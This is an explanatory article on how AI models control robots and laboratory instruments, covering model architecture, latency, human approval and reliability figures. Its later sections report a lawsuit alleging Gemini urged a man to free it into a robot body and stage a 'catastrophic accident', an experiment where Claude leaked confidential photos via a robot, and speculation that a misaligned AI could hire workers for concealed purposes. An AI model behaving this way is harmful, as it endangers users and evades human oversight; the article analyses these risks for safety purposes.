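# AI-controlled robots and automated laboratories: what changes when a model can act on the physical world

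## How does an AI model control a machine?

An AI-controlled machine is a physical device, such as a robot arm, a humanoid robot or a laboratory instrument, whose movements or settings depend on the output of an AI model. The model takes in images, text and sensor readings and outputs text or numbers. Actuators, such as motors, pumps, valves and heaters, turn signals into physical effects. Several layers of ordinary software and electronics connect the model to the actuators, and the machine's safety depends a good deal on how tasks are divided among these layers.

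A conventional industrial robot, such as an arm that welds car bodies, repeats a fixed program. An engineer records a series of positions, and the robot's controller computes a smooth path through them for the arm to follow. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), an announcement from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes most robots as either pre-programmed for narrow tasks or teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them from a distance. A fixed program works as long as every part arrives in the same place. A firm that packs e-commerce orders says, in a statement on the website of the American start-up Physical Intelligence, that traditional automation is often too rigid for its trade, where the items, the soft packaging and the workflow all vary. Robots run by AI models have begun to do this less regular kind of work. *Robots de Google hacen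 más de 200 tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany took loose parts out of bulk containers and sorted them into trays in the order that each car on the line needed.

AI models control machines in two ways. In robot arms and humanoids, a neural network usually specifies the movements directly, many times a second. In laboratories, an agent more often sends commands such as "set temperature" to an instrument, which carries them out itself. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results.

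### From a sentence to motor current

In July 2026, Google DeepMind showed Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, responding to the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and set it down in the bin.

In Google's design, an embodied reasoning model watches the scene, plans the steps and hands each one to another model or tool. For the watering can, the steps might include "walk to the table" and "pick up the watering can". Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*, describes how this works. The developer lists what the robot can do as functions, each with a name, a description and parameters. The model receives camera frames, at most one a second, and returns text. When that text is a function call, the developer's program runs the function on the robot and sends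 back the result, and the model then selects the next action. Physical actions must be labelled "blocking" so that the model waits for the robot to finish before making another call.

Video frames alone do not trigger a response from the model. The guide therefore recommends a "heartbeat", in which the program sends the latest frame and a short written prompt once a second. The model then replies that the step is going well, calls for the next step, or ends the task. One decision a second is fast enough for choosing between steps but slow for reacting to anything that happens within a step. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model identifies the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, which can be long enough for a cup to overflow.

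The step then goes to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a small VLA, lists the inputs as text, images and the robot's readings of its own joints, and the outputs as "robot actions as numerical values". Those numbers are typically target positions for the joints or the hand. VLAs output them in chunks, which are short sequences of future movements. The first-generation system in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) took about 250 milliseconds to get from a camera image to a chunk, but each chunk held many targets, so the robot still had a new one 50 times a second. At those rates, the robot made about a dozen small movements while the system computed the next chunk.

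Google has not disclosed how fast the lower layers of its newer system run, but Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has published speeds for its own. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a top layer that slowly interprets the scene and the instruction, a middle layer that turns all the sensor data into targets for every joint 200 times a second, and a small network at the bottom that sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second, handling balance and contact with objects. The top layer of an earlier version, described in Figure's *Helix*, ran at 7 to 9 cycles a second. Figure's top layer passes down a list of numbers that can't be directly translated into words, whereas Google's planner issues a function call that an engineer can read in a log.

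What remains is to turn a target into a force. In a common arrangement, each joint's controller computes a torque

$$\tau = K_p(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $q^*$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot q$ the speed of the joint, while the constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how stiffly the joint holds its target and how strongly it damps its own motion. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the drive electronics convert the torque into a current and correct that current thousands of times a second. No AI model takes part in this last step. If the watering can is fuller than the demonstrations led the VLA to expect, the arm sags below its target, the gap $q^* - q$ grows, and the current rises with no new output from the VLA at all.

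In factories, the lower layers are often the ones already in place. According to *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), software can convert a VLA's outputs into the command languages of existing industrial arms and send them straight to the manufacturer's controllers. The neural network then replaces little more than the positions an engineer would have recorded.

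### Training a vision-language-action model

Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet, because it has general knowledge that no collection of robot data contains. For example, Figure reports that its robot reached for a toy cactus when asked to pick up "the desert item".

The developers then train the network further on demonstrations, most of them teleoperated, meaning that a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and movements. Each recording gets a written instruction, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the operator's movements when given the images and the instruction. For the first Gemini Robotics, Google's staff operated a fleet of two-armed research robots for twelve months and gathered thousands of hours of demonstrations,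 to which they added web documents, code and images. Figure used about 500 hours of demonstrations for the first Helix and had a vision-language model write the instructions afterwards, by showing it each video clip and asking what instruction would have produced the action.

Teleoperation is slow and expensive, so developers look for substitutes. Infobae reports that for Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, developers combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials, which another Google model generated from scenes filmed with real cameras. The balance network in Helix 02 trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Adapting an existing model to a new body takes far less data. According to Parada, a new two-armed robot needs a few hours of data, typically under 200 examples.

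Training by imitation scores a network on how closely its movements match the operator's, with no separate term for force or danger. A hard shove counts as an error only because the operator did not shove. Google DeepMind therefore advises developers to combine its on-board VLA with an embodied reasoning model to catch dangers that depend on meaning, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and protective functions in the hardware.

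VLAs differ most in the form of their output. The earliest ones treated movement as a kind of text. A language model produces tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In one popular method, described in the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, designers reassign the least-used tokens as "action tokens", each of which stands for a small range of movement. If a wrist turns through 180 degrees and the designers divide that into 256 ranges, each token covers about 0.7 of a degree. The method needs a token for every joint at every moment, which is redundant and slows both training and use, according to *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026). Later designs compress a whole chunk of movement into fewer tokens.

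Many recent VLAs leave the vocabulary behind. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) traces the shift to a separate network, the action expert, which produces continuous movements by diffusion or by a related method called flow matching. The large vision-language model processes the images and the instruction once. The action expert then starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a usable chunk, consulting the larger model's result at every step. *VLAFlow* (2026) is built this way. In the usual formulation, with $\mathbf{a}$ for the demonstrated chunk and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ for random noise, training mixes the two,

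$$\mathbf{x}_t = (1-t)\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon} + t\,\mathbf{a}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and teaches the network to predict the direction $\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ that leads from the noise to the movement. On the robot there is no demonstration to consult, so the network begins at pure noise and follows its own predictions. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same scene and instruction can yield somewhat different movements.

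The action expert is usually smaller than the language model it works with. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 pairs a language model of four billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The first Helix also had a separate action network, with only 80 million parameters, but that network predicted movements directly, without using tokens or noise. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers* proposes letting the large model read the half-refined movement as well, so that it takes part in every refinement step. Some developers drop the language-model core and use one large diffusion model that takes the written instruction as an input.

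### Commands, drivers and scripts

An agent that operates a laboratory heater has a much easier job than a VLA. It outputs a command such as "set temperature to 37 °C", and software called a driver translates this into the instrument's own code. The instrument then compares its thermometer reading with the set temperature and adjusts the heating element by itself. The agent can read the temperature back through the same driver and go on to its next step. It doesn't need to be fast, because the heater holds its temperature even if the agent stalls for a minute. The weak point is the agent's choice of command, since the heater will hold whatever temperature it is set to, even if that temperature is wrong.

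Connecting AI models to machines has been difficult in practice because every instrument has its own code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says laboratories and factories typically need weeks or months to connect their equipment, because most devices do not communicate with each other and specialists have to build each link by hand. In August 2026, Anthropic opened its Model Hardware Standard to a first group of users. This shared specification lets AI agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms through drivers that have a common form.

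An agent can control a machine by writing a script, a fixed list of commands that runs without the agent. In all four of the pilot projects that Anthropic published, the agent wrote such a script, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an outside commentary on the specification. A machine controlled this way works much like a conventional industrial robot, except that an AI model writes the program instead of an engineer. A person can read the script before it runs, and it issues the same commands every time, but it handles only the situations it was written for. A live agent can respond to unexpected results, but every step then depends on a new model output that nobody has reviewed.

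The distinction between commanding a machine and moving it directly is blurry. Google's embodied reasoning model can operate Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, without a VLA by calling the manufacturer's own functions for walking and moving the arm. Controlling a robot through code works less well when the task needs dexterity, which is a large part of why developers build VLAs. In the 2025 *Gemini Robotics* experiments, an embodied reasoning model that wrote code to control two arms managed some simple handovers but failed every attempt to fold a dress, mostly because its grasps were not precise enough.

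Two kinds of laboratory rely on commands and scripts. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines perform them, and the software uses the results to choose the next experiment. The software may be a statistical program that searches for the best mixture of ingredients, or an agent that also reads papers and writes the instrument scripts. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely by sending instructions. Staff load the samples and maintain the machines, and the customer receives the data. A laboratory can be both kinds at once, and a cloud laboratory's customer can be an AI agent.

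### In the cloud or on the robot

A large model needs powerful processors, which are heavy and draw a lot of electricity. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) identifies this as the bottleneck, since a network with billions of parameters is hard to run on a robot with limited battery and payload. Running the model on a remote server solves that problem and can save money, because several robots can share the server. The X Square Robot Team's company has hundreds of robots at work that are driven by vision-language-action (VLA) models. In *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), the team served 18 robots from a single graphics processor with one model and 24 with another.

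The price is delay. For a robot that needs ten new outputs a second, each cycle may last 100 milliseconds. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks* gives the example of a two-armed system whose VLA takes 70 to 80 of those on a cloud processor, which leaves 20 to 30 for the network and for moving the images around. *vla.cpp* (2026) shows what happens when the total grows. An industrial arm carried out 25 movements at 20 a second and then stood still until the next chunk arrived, so that its effective rate was roughly

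$$f = \frac{S}{L + S\,\Delta t}$$

with $S$ the number of movements in a chunk, $\Delta t$ the time for each and $L$ the wait for a reply. Across four ways of running the model, the wait ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds and the rate fell from 17.7 movements a second to 5.0. In the slowest case the arm moved for 1.25 seconds and then waited almost three times as long.

A robot can avoid pausing by requesting the next chunk of movements while it carries out the current one, but the new chunk is then based on images that are out of date when it arrives. X Square's controller reduces this problem by making the first few movements of each new chunk match those the robot has already committed to. However, the more movements the robot commits to, the longer it acts on old images. This matters little while an arm moves through empty air, but a great deal when it grips or pushes something. When X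 Square added 200 milliseconds to the delivery of each chunk, its robots' parcel output fell by 29.6%.

Running the model on the robot removes the network delay but leaves the other delays. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured about 50 milliseconds for a camera image to reach the program, 62 for the model to run and 15 for the robot to start following a command, so the model accounts for just under half of the total.

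On-board models have also been weaker. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* reported that Google's 2025 version had lower success rates than the cloud model on tasks that needed complex reasoning. The model card of its 2026 successor still lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as limitations. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Figure instead runs all of the first Helix on two small processors inside the robot, which affects security because anyone who has the robot also has physical access to the model. The first Gemini Robotics ran a large network in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot to make up for the delay.

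Losing its connection doesn't affect a robot that carries its whole model on board, but a robot that depends on a server can only finish the movements left in its queue. When X Square's robots run out, their controller pauses them until a new chunk of movements arrives. Pausing is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor beside a conveyor belt. A walking humanoid has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright, so its balance controller must be on board even if other software runs in the cloud.

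## What changes when a model acts instead of advising?

An AI model advises when its output affects the physical world only if a person decides to carry it out. It acts when its output reaches an actuator with no further human decision. A chatbot that recommends 37 °C for a sample is advising, because a technician still has to set the heater. If the same model sends the command "set temperature to 37 °C" to that heater through a driver, it is acting.

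### What the person contributes

Instructions in ordinary language leave out most of what makes an action safe. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." A human carer tests the water with her hand and knows that an old person's skin burns easily. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems with bodies, describes the general problem that reasoning in language skips over the force, friction and timing on which physical safety depends. It reports that robot arms have used too much force after misreading instructions such as "clear the area". A person who got that instruction from a chatbot would move the glassware first, probably without thinking of it as a safety measure.

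Carrying out advice also takes skill. Instructions for welding a cracked bracket are of little use to someone who can't weld. The need for skill is usually just a nuisance, but it also holds back people who want help with something dangerous, such as a weapon.

When a model only advises, a technician has to find the sample, walk to the bench and warm up the equipment. During that delay, she may have second thoughts or a colleague may ask what she is doing. She can also refuse outright. Unlike a robot, she has a job or licence to lose, and a court can hold her responsible if someone gets hurt, so she has a reason to check before she goes ahead.

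How much a person's judgement helps depends on the person. A tired technician who copies whatever number is on the screen adds a few minutes' delay but no judgement. People also make mistakes that machines don't, such as skipping a tube in a rack of 96 or reading 1.0 as 10, so taking the person out removes those mistakes as well as the judgement.

When no person has to carry out a model's advice, only the model itself can refuse a harmful request. Developers train chatbots to decline such requests, but the Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit that promotes research on robot safety, doubts that this training carries over to robots. It cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave the picture to the user. According to the Institute, the same model refuses to disclose a user's secrets in text.

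### Speed, numbers and errors that build up

The most obvious change is speed. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see. In that time, a VLA that outputs 50 targets a second sends about a dozen to the joints, so nobody can review the targets one by one.

Direct action also lets one model run many machines, such as the 24 robots that X Square served from one processor. If the shared model misjudges the position of transparent bottles, all 24 robots will make the same error, possibly at about the same time, whereas if 24 technicians read the same bad recommendation, some of them may notice that it is wrong. The Physical AI Safety Institute makes the same point about security, since one compromised model or update channel affects a whole fleet. But a correction also reaches the whole fleet at once, which a training course for technicians can't do.

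Ma and colleagues contrast text and recommendations, which people can take back, with physical actions, which they often can't. Overheated samples stay spoiled, for example, and broken fingers take weeks to heal. There are exceptions, since a robot can move a tray back from the wrong shelf and nobody can recall an email that a customer has already read. It therefore makes sense to sort actions by whether they can be reversed and give the irreversible ones more scrutiny.

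The survey's most useful observation is that errors grow as they pass through a robot's software, because its components rarely pass on how uncertain their estimates are. Suppose the vision system places a bottle two centimetres to the left of its true position. The planner treats that estimate as exact, so the arm reaches for the wrong spot and knocks the bottle over, although no single component has failed badly. Steps that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. An empty 100-millilitre beaker can hold ten pours of 10 millilitres, but the eleventh will make it overflow.

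A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. If a task has $n$ steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of finishing without an error is

$$P = p^n$$

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%. For the 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

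This is too pessimistic for a robot that watches its own work, because it can pick up a part that it has dropped. If the robot notices a fraction $d$ of its failures and tries once more, each step succeeds with probability

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

For $d = 0.9$ that comes to about 0.9989, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. So most of the damage comes from errors that neither the machine nor a person notices. Someone who carries out advice by hand is present at every step and can notice errors along the way. When the model acts directly, somebody has to design the system so that errors can be noticed.

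### Four degrees of authority

Between a chatbot and a robot that works alone at night there are intermediate arrangements. It helps to separate four degrees of authority.

| Degree of authority | What the person does | Laboratory task | Factory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides and carries out the action | A model suggests a temperature for the next run, and a technician sets the heater | A model reads a motor's vibration data and recommends a new bearing, which a mechanic fits |
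| Action after approval | Checks a proposal before the machine starts | An agent drafts a list of liquid transfers, and a scientist reads it and presses start | A model plans a new path for a robot arm, and an engineer approves it before the arm moves |
| Action under supervision | Watches and can stop the machine | An agent runs a series of heating steps while a technician follows the readings | A humanoid sorts loose parts into trays while a worker stands by with a stop button |
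| Unsupervised action | Sees the results afterwards | A self-driving laboratory chooses and runs experiments overnight | A robot packs parcels through the night, and staff inspect a sample in the morning |

If a run needs a scientist's approval, it waits until the scientist gives it. A run that a technician is only supervising carries on even if the technician goes to lunch.

Supervision therefore protects people only when there is enough time to step in. The time to notice a problem, decide what to do and bring the machine to a halt must be shorter than the time the machine needs to do harm:

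$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

A worker has ample time to stop a heater that takes ten minutes to reach a dangerous temperature, but she cannot react fast enough to stop a gripper that closes in a third of a second, even if she is standing beside it with a stop button. Putting her in charge of twenty robots makes her slower to notice a problem with any one of them, because she is usually looking at one of the other nineteen.

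These degrees apply to each task rather than to the machine as a whole. An agent might read a thermometer without supervision, heat a sample while someone watches, and need approval before it opens a gas valve. Readers therefore learn little when a company calls its robot "supervised" unless it also specifies which actions are supervised.

Scripts that an agent writes, as in Anthropic's pilot projects, are hard to classify. A laboratory could reasonably call them ordinary automation because no model is involved when the machine moves, but a model chose every command. A sensible classification depends on what people did between the writing and the running. The machine acted after approval if a chemist read the script line by line before starting it. If she started it without reading it and left the room, the action was unsupervised, even though the log has her name.

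Approval of a script can also become outdated. A chemist may approve one on Monday, when the rack is full, and a colleague may run it on Friday, when half the tubes are missing. Ma and colleagues argue that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, so checking only once, before execution, is not enough. Withdrawing the agent's permissions also doesn't delete a script already stored on an instrument. A careful laboratory would tie each approval to one version of the script, one arrangement of the equipment and an expiry date.

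### Why nobody can approve every movement

Rachman and colleagues calculate how quickly small error rates add up. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is technically impressive, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Those mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

The natural remedy is to have a person approve each movement first. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer catches 90% of the errors and needs five seconds per movement. With $N$ movements, reliability $r$, a catch rate $c$ and a review time $t$, the remaining errors $E$ and the total time $T$ are

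$$E = N(1-r)(1-c) = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10$$

$$T = Nt = 10{,}000 \times 5\ \text{s} = 50{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 13.9\ \text{hours}$$

Ten errors still get through, and checking a single robot's work takes almost 14 hours. Ten robots would need 17 or 18 reviewers working eight hours each, and a company could instead hire those people to do the work by hand.

Making the robot more reliable doesn't solve the problem, because review time depends on the number of movements, not the number of errors. At 99.99% reliability the robot makes one mistake a day, and the reviewer still spends almost 14 hours looking for it. She will probably also catch less than 90% of mistakes, since it's hard to stay alert when 9,999 out of 10,000 proposals are fine. False alarms make matters worse. If she wrongly rejects 2% of the original robot's good movements, she stops it 198 times a day by mistake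 and 90 times correctly, so about two thirds of her interventions are mistakes. A reviewer who is wrong that often would start to trust the robot more than herself.

People therefore have to approve plans and set limits instead of approving each movement. If a typical task takes 50 movements, 10,000 movements make up 200 tasks, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each plan can review them all in three hours and 20 minutes. Many plans will be nearly identical, which cuts the time further. Limits on force, speed or temperature take even less time, because an engineer sets each one once and it applies to every movement without further review.

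Reviewing plans and setting limits prevent different mistakes. Someone reading a plan can see that the robot will pick up the wrong bottle, but not that its grip will slip. A force limit stops an arm from crushing a bottle, but not from gently emptying the right bottle into the wrong tank. The objection from Ma and colleagues applies here too, because a safe plan may become unsafe if somebody later leaves a cup of coffee on the bench. A plan can account for some of these changes by including conditions, such as stopping if the tray is not in its expected place.

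Individual approval still makes sense for the few actions that nobody can reverse. If 20 of the 10,000 movements are irreversible, a reviewer can spend a minute on each and finish in 20 minutes.

An average of 100 errors a day could mean errors scattered through the day, or a run of them because a camera has shifted on its mount. A robot working around the clock at this pace makes about 417 movements an hour, so with hourly inspections a shifted camera can spoil that many results before anyone finds out. How often someone inspects should depend on how many spoiled items the owner can tolerate, which can be very few when the items are patients' samples.

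### When people do what a chatbot tells them

The line between advice and action is less clear than the definitions suggest, because people already carry out chatbots' instructions. A pending lawsuit describes an extreme example. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports that Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in San Jose, California, in March 2026, alleging wrongful death and product liability in the death of his son Jonathan.

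According to the complaint, Google's chatbot Gemini convinced Jonathan Gavalas that it was conscious, that they were in love and that he had to free it from captivity. In late September 2025 it allegedly sent him to a storage centre near Miami International Airport, where a truck was supposed to arrive with a humanoid robot that would become the chatbot's body. The complaint alleges that Gemini told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no records or witnesses. He went in tactical gear, armed with knives, but no truck came. On 1 October the chatbot allegedly sent him back for a medical mannequin, with a door code that didn't work. He killed himself the next day.

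Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that the chatbot told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google conceded that "AI models are not perfect". Wallman reports in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* that a Google spokesperson also called the exchanges fantasy role-playing.

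The chat transcripts lend some support to both sides. The Wall Street Journal reviewed them for an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and it sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed each time. It is less clear what safeguards Google had. The complaint alleges that the account triggered 38 flags for sensitive content without any intervention, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told O'Brien that he didn't know whether human reviewers ever received the most alarming conversations.

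Google's legal defence depends on Gemini having produced only words. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the claims are about the chatbot's output, and that product defect law covers tangible things, not ideas and their effect on listeners. Applying it to ideas would raise questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The family's lawyers replied that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). Whatever the court decides, Google's argument would be much harder to make for a model that sets the angles of a robot's joints.

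If the allegations are true, most of what a person normally contributes was missing. Gavalas's judgement had failed, and he didn't refuse. He had plenty of time to reconsider, including during the drive, but it didn't lead him to turn back. Checking the instructions against the world may even have made things worse. Edelson, the lawyer for Gavalas's father, argues that the real addresses strengthened Gavalas's belief, and that finding an empty lot might have made him suspicious.

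Delay gives other people a chance to intervene, but they may not take it. O'Brien also describes a Canadian case in which OpenAI identified a user's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered alerting the police. The company banned the account, but the user opened a second one, and in February 2026 she killed eight people. Nothing O'Brien describes suggests that a chatbot told her to do it. People had about eight months to intervene, far longer than they would have to stop a robot that was already moving.

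### Is the need for a human helper a bottleneck?

The Physical AI Safety Institute uses the Gavalas case to argue that robots would remove an important protection. Today, an AI system that aims at a harmful physical result often has to convince a person to act for it, and that person may refuse, hesitate or give up. The Institute calls this a bottleneck. Gavalas got tired of waiting for the truck and went home. The Institute argues that the bottleneck would not have prevented the harm if the AI had been controlling a robot.

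The case doesn't support that conclusion very well. Legal Newsline's *Lawsuit* quotes the complaint's claim that the only thing that prevented the attack "was that no truck appeared". On that account, the person was willing to act, and the plan failed because the truck was imaginary. A robot at the same storage centre would have failed for the same reason. If the complaint is accurate, the case does show that a chatbot can get through the bottleneck by using a vulnerable person, without a robot.

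The Institute concedes that today's most advanced AI systems could more easily get people to do things than do them with a robot, because skilled handling of objects is still so difficult. It expects this to change soon because investors are putting billions of dollars into general-purpose robots. It also concedes that Gemini's alleged behaviour grew out of a long conversation with one man, and says it knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted. But it argues that household robots will also have long conversations with people, and will probably remember them.

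An AI system with access to money could also pay people to help it instead of persuading them. It could hire workers for ordinary-looking jobs without telling them what the jobs were for. The need for human help would then be a weaker safeguard, since workers can only refuse a harmful purpose they can see. It restricts plainly violent acts the most, and does very little to restrict deliveries, repairs and routine laboratory work.

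Still, relying on hired workers preserves some protection that is lost when an AI only has to persuade a single believer. Workers act at human speed, want payment and instructions, talk to their families, and sometimes question the purpose of a job. Replacing a hundred of them with robots running the same model would remove a hundred different possible witnesses, which is why the human bottleneck matters most in arguments about misaligned AI acting on a large scale. Even then, the robots would depend on people for as long as they needed someone to repair them, supply parts and pay the electricity bill.

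## How reliable are AI-controlled robots, and what accidents have happened?

AI models control only a small share of the world's robots. Rachman and colleagues estimate that about 5 million industrial robots are in use, with the largest share in China, and most of them repeat a single job such as spray-painting cars. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and are forecast to ship about 82,000 in 2026. Falling prices have helped. The average humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree cost 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025, 72% less than in 2023, according to the Hindustan Times. But few humanoids have regular jobs yet. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, the newspaper reports.

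Almost all the figures on how well AI-controlled robots perform come from pilots, demonstrations and simulations. The official injury records are almost all about older robots that run fixed programs.

### Success rates in factories and homes

Robots do best in surroundings arranged for them. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that warehouse picking was the only industrial handling task that robots had mastered commercially. Roboticists told them that reliability there was over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that picks goods from storage pods at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. It works in an area that people stay out of.

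Success rates drop as the work gets less regular. According to the review, a Figure humanoid turned and sorted parcels with about 95% accuracy in a one-hour uncut video, at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of hard household challenges, such as unlocking a door with a key. A robot can partly make up for being slower than a person by working 20 hours a day. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, meaning success with objects and places that the robot has not practised on.

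Google's results show a similar range. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the product page for the model released in July 2026, lists screwing in a light bulb among the delicate actions the model makes possible. In the company's own tests, the model reportedly succeeded at this task in 36% of trials. The launch video showed a robot doing it properly, and Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google had trained the model specifically for every task in that video. Such a demonstration shows that the robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds.

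Gemini Robotics 2.5, which followed in November, had a 96% success rate in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Apollo 2 humanoids sorted metal brackets into trays on working production lines and filled gaps in the trays without help. The figure is Google's own, and Infobae doesn't give the number of trials or specify whether the 96% refers to brackets or whole trays. If it refers to brackets and a tray holds ten, about a third of trays would contain a mistake before any correction. In the laboratory, Google tested more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before. These gains are relative, so a task with a 36% success rate would reach only 72% even if the rate doubled.

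Figure has published more about how much work its robots do than about how often they make errors. By its own account, its robots spent about eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures. The company's target was over 99% correct placement per shift. Robots that only just met this target would have misplaced about 900 of those parts. Figure's newer model, Helix 2.5, reportedly completed only 56% of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. Objects and furniture in a home change often, whereas a factory can keep its fixtures in one place for years.

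### Why the last four per cent is hard

Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects the last 4% of failures to be difficult to eliminate in a robot that succeeds 96% of the time, UA.News reports. His colleague Carolina Parada says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. For example, a developer can make bracket sorting nearly perfect by keeping the lighting, containers and bracket types constant, but each restriction makes the robot more like the rigid machine it was supposed to replace.

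Reliability is hard to improve partly because developers have fewer failures to learn from as the robot gets better. A robot that fails 4% of the time provides about one failure in every 25 attempts, while one that fails 0.1% of the time provides about one in every 1,000. Consecutive failures may also have unrelated causes, such as two brackets hooked together and then a patch of glare. Demonstrations are only a limited substitute, because a skilled operator seldom gets into the situations from which the robot needs to recover.

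Proving reliability takes even longer. Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. To conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $\varepsilon$, its developers need

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

It takes about 300 flawless trials to support a claim of a 99% success rate and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. At one trial a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours. To support 99.99% at that pace, the robot would have to run day and night for about three weeks without a mistake. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developers retrain the model.

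Robots can perform narrow tasks with near-perfect reliability. RL-100, a research system that learns from human demonstrations and then from trial and error on real robots, completed all 1,000 of its test episodes across eight tasks. It also ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing. By the formula above, 1,000 successes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30 failures in 10,000 attempts. The seven-hour run was also too short to reveal much of the wear that builds up over months.

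Better AI models alone can't stop robots from wearing out. The Hindustan Times points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Wires that bend with every movement eventually snap. Reflex, an American maker of wheeled humanoids, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends.

Simulated practice has its own weakness, which Nvidia's director of robotics, Jim Fan, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that has rehearsed a movement millions of times in simulation can perform it well, like a gymnast doing a routine blindfolded, until it meets something that was not in the simulation, such as a kerb or a small child.

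### General-purpose models as robot controllers

As of July 2026, the evidence suggested that general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, were poor at operating robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested several of them on steering a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best one, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its attempts, and many completed none. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The simulator also paused while the models computed, an advantage they would not have with a real robot. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds.

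The models succeeded far more often when they could direct a VLA than when they controlled the robot directly, although the pair still did worse than the VLA alone. Berman and colleagues expected progress, but not necessarily within two months.

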